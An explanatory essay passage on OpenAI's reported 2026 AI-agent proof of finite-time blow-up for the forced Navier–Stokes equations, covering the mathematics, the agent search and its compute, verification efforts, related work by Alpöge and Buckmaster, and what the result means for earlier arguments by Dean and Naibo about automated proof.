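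Moalla and colleagues addressed this by testing some models on problems that were newer than the models or whose solutions were not yet available. GPT-5.2, running in h1, solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. The developers of another system, Numina-Lean-Agent, had designed a special workflow with a $1,000 budget for one of these problems, which h1 solved for $81.52. The 2026 olympiad problems were also new to GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain h1's success in general, though they may have raised its PutnamBench score and made specialised workflows look less useful there than they are on new mathematics.

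## The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down in these equations. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a large group of AI agents had proved that it can.

### What the problem asks

For a fluid that cannot be compressed, and with suitable units, the equations are

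∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + Δu + f and ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is any outside force. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in a smaller and smaller region. The term Δu is viscosity, or internal friction, which spreads the motion out again. The problem is whether concentration can ever win, so that the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity or a blow-up.

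Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. A singularity therefore occurs only in the equations and has no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The Clay Mathematics Institute would accept a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
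| A | infinite | none | motion that starts smooth always stays smooth |
| B | repeats in every direction | none | the same |
| C | infinite | any smooth force allowed | some smooth motion breaks down |
| D | repeats in every direction | any smooth force allowed | the same |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem, under which a fluid pushed by an external force can stop flowing smoothly. The proof leaves open statements A and B, under which a fluid with no external force always stays smooth.

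OpenAI also announced that it would not claim the $1 million prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this as a reason for doubt, since a company that had clearly solved the problem would want the prize. OpenAI's decision is weak evidence against the proof. Statement C explicitly allows a smooth force, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it had been solved.

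### A vortex and its pulses

In OpenAI's proof, a smooth force sets a resting fluid spinning, and the fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, give the proportions. Apart from a small correction, each time the radius of the vortex's core halves, its length also halves, its speed doubles, and the time left before the singularity falls to a quarter. The core then has an eighth of its former volume. Kinetic energy depends on volume times speed squared, so it falls by half. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays finite. The correction makes the length shrink slightly more slowly than the radius, so the core becomes thinner relative to its length.

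To satisfy the equations, the vortex alone would need a force that also becomes infinite, but the problem allows only smooth forces. The proof therefore adds rapid oscillations, or pulses, in a ring around the core. Their velocity averages to zero, but the momentum they carry depends on products of velocities, which need not average to zero. For example, cos x averages 0 over a full cycle, but cos² x averages ½.

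As Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, the vortex first amplifies each pulse, and viscosity then damps it. The average momentum of the pulses replaces the infinite part of the force. This leaves smaller errors, which the proof reduces with repeated corrections until the remaining force is smooth even at the moment of the singularity.

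### How OpenAI ran the search

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. While training continued, they set the model to work on all six open Millennium problems and some other problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

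The model ran as a large number of agents at once, in groups whose members could exchange messages. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it did not have to guess the answer in advance.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The agents proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and later switched them to a further trained version of the model.

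| | Euler, no force | Navier–Stokes, smooth force |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | nearly 100 | about 10,000 at once |
| Time | about 50 hours | about 88 hours |
| Agent-hours, at most | about 5,000 | about 880,000 |

The second total is an upper limit because the effort began with far fewer than 10,000 agents. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

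OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing a formal proof was excruciatingly tedious until very recently.

Staff also guided the search as it ran. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

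All these figures come from OpenAI. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that the company's mathematical papers describe no method. As a result, nobody outside the company can repeat the run.

### What compute contributed

The agents did not find the proof by brute force. A hundred two-way choices give about 10^30 possible paths. If each of the 130 billion tokens had tested a complete path, they would have covered every combination of only about 37 choices. A budget 1,000 times larger would have covered about 47. Lei and Ren's account of the proof takes more than 280 pages and involves far more than 47 choices, so the agents must have rejected almost all the wrong paths without exploring them.

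The structure of the proof also made the search easier. Part II of Lei and Ren's account relies on only a short list of facts about the vortex, so a reader who accepts those facts can skip Part I. Agents could work on such parts separately, which reduces the search just as dividing a proof into lemmas does.

Compute was still essential, both for training the model and for running a search that no small team could have afforded. OpenAI has not published how much compute the training took. We also can't tell how much the training and the search each contributed, because OpenAI has not reported giving an older model the same budget or running the new model with a tenth as many agents.

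The Euler result was also major, and it took less than a hundredth of the agent-hours that Navier–Stokes did, if the Navier–Stokes run came anywhere near its upper limit. So the new model could do important mathematics without 10,000 agents. This suggests that the quality of the model mattered more than the number of copies, but the two problems may differ greatly in difficulty.

### The cascade method

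Mathematicians had already come much closer to solving the problem. Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, recalls that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions, and found that the Euler equations seemed to blow up. Most later work combined computer simulation with strict limits on the possible errors.

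Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, took a different approach that needed no computer. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*:

1. Start with a smooth flow that satisfies the equations under a smooth force.
2. Shortly before the intended blow-up, add a ripple on a much finer scale. The existing flow amplifies the ripple until it dominates.
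3. Choose the ripple so that the combined flow nearly satisfies the equations without any extra force. The small force it does need becomes part of f.
4. Repeat with finer and finer ripples, without end.

The difficulty is in adding up the forces. Suppose the first extra force is a wave of size 1/100 that oscillates 10 times per unit of distance, the second has size 1/10,000 and oscillates 100 times, and so on. The sizes shrink quickly, so the total is finite. But each derivative multiplies the first wave's size by about 10 and the second's by about 100, so after two derivatives all the waves are about equally large and the infinite sum no longer converges. For the total force to be smooth, the waves have to shrink faster than any fixed power of their frequency grows.

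By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to prove blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth. With a lot of help from AI, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University then proved blow-up with a smooth force. They announced this about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Tao wrote that night that their variant was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

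Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's proof seems to use that work less directly. Tao (2026) explained in a shorter post that the ripples in the cascade method hardly affect the larger flow, whereas the vortex in OpenAI's proof depends on the pulses acting back on it. Lei and Ren connect this use of oscillations to convex integration, an older technique for fluid equations. The two proofs still share the idea that a large flow can amplify a much finer one.

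OpenAI's agents therefore started from a published literature that contained most of the general ideas, and they had access to a stored copy of the internet. They found a combination that worked and carried out a very long construction. Ten years earlier, agents with the same computing power would have had much less to build on.

### Whether unpublished work helped

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for nearly a year, using both Codex and Anthropic's Claude. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. If OpenAI's model had learned from their Codex sessions, some of its apparent insight would have come from them.

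The Pioneer quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer his question about training. He added that he was not making an accusation. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products probably did not help improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

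OpenAI also points out that the proofs are very different, and Lei and Ren's comparison supports this. A different proof could still have benefited from the pair's work, so whether OpenAI's did remains open. In any case, OpenAI began its effort and committed the compute because of a false rumour that the pair had solved a Millennium problem.

Alpöge and Buckmaster's own work relied more on human direction. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) applies the cascade method to a simpler equation for fluid in a porous material. The three mathematicians explain that they supplied the ideas for adapting the method, while the models reconstructed the earlier argument, kept track of the constants, and wrote most of the text and the Lean proof. So compute can also replace a great deal of mathematical labour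 when people supply the plan.

### How far mathematicians have checked the proof

Lean has accepted the proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Clay Institute's problem. On 10 September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* described the proof as not yet independently verified.

Lei and Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, have since provided the best evidence that OpenAI's proof is correct. They rewrote the whole argument in two preprints, from September and November, and call OpenAI's work "a major advance". They claim no original contribution, but they did simplify some steps. For example, they reconstruct the pressure once in each round of corrections, whereas OpenAI's version also does so at intermediate points. Mathematicians who can simplify a proof have probably understood it,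 and rerunning Lean cannot provide that kind of evidence. The preprints have not been peer reviewed.

A Lean proof may also be correct when the accompanying paper is not. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) cites Hansen's October preprint *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, whose subtitle warns that Lean verification of a machine translation does not guarantee a correct proof in ordinary language. An error in OpenAI's paper would matter to anyone trying to learn from it, but would not make the verified theorem false.

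The Clay Mathematics Institute cannot recognise the result for some time. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it considers a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication in a suitable outlet and other mathematicians have accepted it. In November 2026, *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* still cited the proof as a preprint on OpenAI's website, so the two-year wait had probably not begun.

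The problem without an outside force is less settled. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper and a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without one. This result is stronger than OpenAI's, since it would show that statement A is false and also prove C, because a force of zero is smooth. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finds the strategy broadly clear but thinks the paper still needs a lot of work. The proof starts from an approximate solution that a computer calculates numerically, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, as of 25 November the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and nobody outside the team had reported checking that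 the formal statement was the right one.

### Problems the agents did not solve

OpenAI's agents tried six Millennium problems and solved one, Navier–Stokes. The other five included the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. The agents used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including the Euler problem. The five failures are weak evidence about what the model could do, because OpenAI moved agents away from those problems partway through the run.

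One of these failures lasted only about ten weeks before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, Hindustan Times reports. Claude then supplied key steps that he did not yet fully follow. This attempt used a different model from OpenAI's, and a mathematician chose its direction, so we can't attribute its success to more compute alone.

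Less famous problems better show how often current models succeed. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, about 3 per cent, on a fixed budget. That is close to the success rate of h1, the simple loop that settled 8 of 236 open targets with an earlier OpenAI model, although the problems were different. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is more capable than Astra and would probably do better. But a good model with a moderate budget evidently does not solve most open problems.

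In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so it is too early to count all 722 as solved problems. If all were verified, they would show that the Navier–Stokes proof was not an isolated success, but we could not calculate the model's success rate without knowing how many problems it had tried.

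### Which of Dean and Naibo's claims this affects

In 2024, Dean and Naibo listed the Navier–Stokes problem among the major open questions of mathematics and knew of no such question that a computer had resolved. If OpenAI's proof stands, a computer has now resolved one.

The result weakens Dean and Naibo's inference from whole classes of statements to the questions mathematicians care about, but it does not affect their premises about the complexity of those classes. They had also argued that earlier automated successes, such as the Robbins problem, had an unusually simple logical form. Statement C does not have that form. It says that there are a starting flow and force for which no smooth solution exists, and a program cannot confirm this by testing one candidate after another.

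Their broader conclusion, that finding proofs will remain difficult for machines, still holds. The proof took several million dollars' worth of computing and regular guidance from staff, and the same effort failed to solve five other problems.

The Navier–Stokes result is a success for automated proof by the standard Dean and Naibo apply to the Robbins problem. They could reply that the computer did not resolve the Navier–Stokes question by itself, because people chose the problem, moved agents to it and passed ideas between groups. But they count EQP's solution of the Robbins problem as a success even though Winker had to supply a target before EQP could solve it.
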